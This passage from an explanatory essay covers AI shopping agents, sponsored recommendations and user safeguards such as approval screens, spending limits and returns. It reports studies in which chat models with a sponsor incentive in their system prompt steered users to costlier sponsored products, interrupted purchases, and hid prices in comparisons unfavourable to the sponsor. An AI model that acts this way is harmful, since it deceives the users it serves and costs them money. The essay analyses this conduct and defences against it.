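The agents in Bansal and colleagues' market made mistakes, but no business had paid for them to favour it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies chat assistants whose operating company gains from recommending a sponsor. Most of the models put the company's incentives ahead of the user's welfare in many of the conflicts tested. In one test, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored product 83% of the time, although it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. In others, GPT-5.1 interrupted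 a purchase to bring up sponsored options 94% of the time, and Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in 24% of comparisons that were unfavourable to the sponsor.

The models differed considerably in how often they recommended the more expensive sponsored flight. According to the marketing firm Goodie, Claude 4.5 Opus did so only 28% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 37%. The difference suggests that developers have some control over this behaviour.

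The researchers simulated the adverts by putting the sponsor's incentive in the system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to its model, according to View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. The results are good evidence that many models will act on such an incentive at the user's expense, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions. ChatGPT does carry advertising on its free and cheapest paid plans. Users normally can't see a system prompt, so they would have trouble finding out if a company had told its model to favour a sponsor.

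This also helps explain why the models in the mock shop avoided sponsored products. There, "Sponsored" was a label on a web page, which a model could treat as a reason for suspicion. In the later study, the incentive came from the company whose instructions the model was supposed to follow.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that adding a roughly thirty-token request for a table removed the sponsor's advantage on every model. This defence doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products. It also works only for users who think to ask and then read the answer, and someone who has handed over the whole purchase may do neither.

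*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on how to price such assistants, points out that the abilities that make an assistant useful can also make its advertising more valuable. Improving an assistant therefore doesn't necessarily reduce its conflict of interest. For example, an assistant that knows Nora needs a winter coat by Friday can help her find one, but advertisers would also pay well to reach her at that moment.

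### Approval, limits and returns

A user can override a ranked list by choosing something else, but when an agent pays on their behalf, they have to stop the purchase in time or get their money back.

| Override | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before purchase | A wrong item, quantity, price or address, if she reads the screen | A better option that the agent didn't show her |
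| Spending limit | Expensive mistakes | Anything wrong that costs less than the limit |
| Return | Wrong sizes, poor quality and things she doesn't want | Overpaying without knowing it, and purchases she can't send back, such as meals |
| Disputed payment | Charges she didn't authorise | Possibly bad choices by an agent that she did authorise |

Asking Nora to approve purchases helps the most, but only if she pays attention. If she approves every coat without looking, asking her is worth 1, the same as not asking, minus the effort of pressing the button. She could easily fall into this habit if the assistant often asks about trivial purchases.

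Spending limits reduce the number of questions the agent asks. For a purchase a tenth as important as the coat, worth +1 or −2, even a perfect answer gains her only 0.6, less than the 1 she loses by being asked. For the coat, the same question leaves her 5 better off. But price is a rough guide to what is at stake. If she is allergic to peanuts, a $4 snack containing them could be a far worse mistake than a $90 lamp. A limit also means that if she does nothing, the agent goes ahead with a purchase below it, whereas an approval rule would have stopped the purchase.

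Returns make it less important to ask first. Suppose Nora can send back a bad coat and lose only 4 through the trouble of returning it, instead of the 20 she would lose by keeping it. Buying at once is then worth 7 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, only 1.2 less than asking. If she notices the problem in time with only half of the bad coats, the value of buying at once falls to 3.4. An agent that buys first may be quite a good arrangement for clothes from a shop with free returns, but it would be a terrible one for non-refundable flights.

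Companies differ on who pays when an agent makes a mistaken purchase that can't be returned. OpenAI says people who use ChatGPT Wallet can still dispute transactions. American Express and Stripe offer some protection against mistaken purchases by AI, according to Realtid, but Best Buy's terms treat an agent's purchase as the customer's own.

A sponsored choice that is merely worse than the alternatives can get past all of these checks. Suppose a flight is worth up to $600 to Nora, and her agent proposes a sponsored one at $500 when another airline would take her for $260. The approval screen is accurate, the price is within her limit, and she is right that she is better off going than staying home. She approves it, enjoys the trip and sees no reason to complain, although the agent has cost her $240. To catch this, she would have to compare prices herself or get a second opinion from an assistant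 that earns nothing from the sale.
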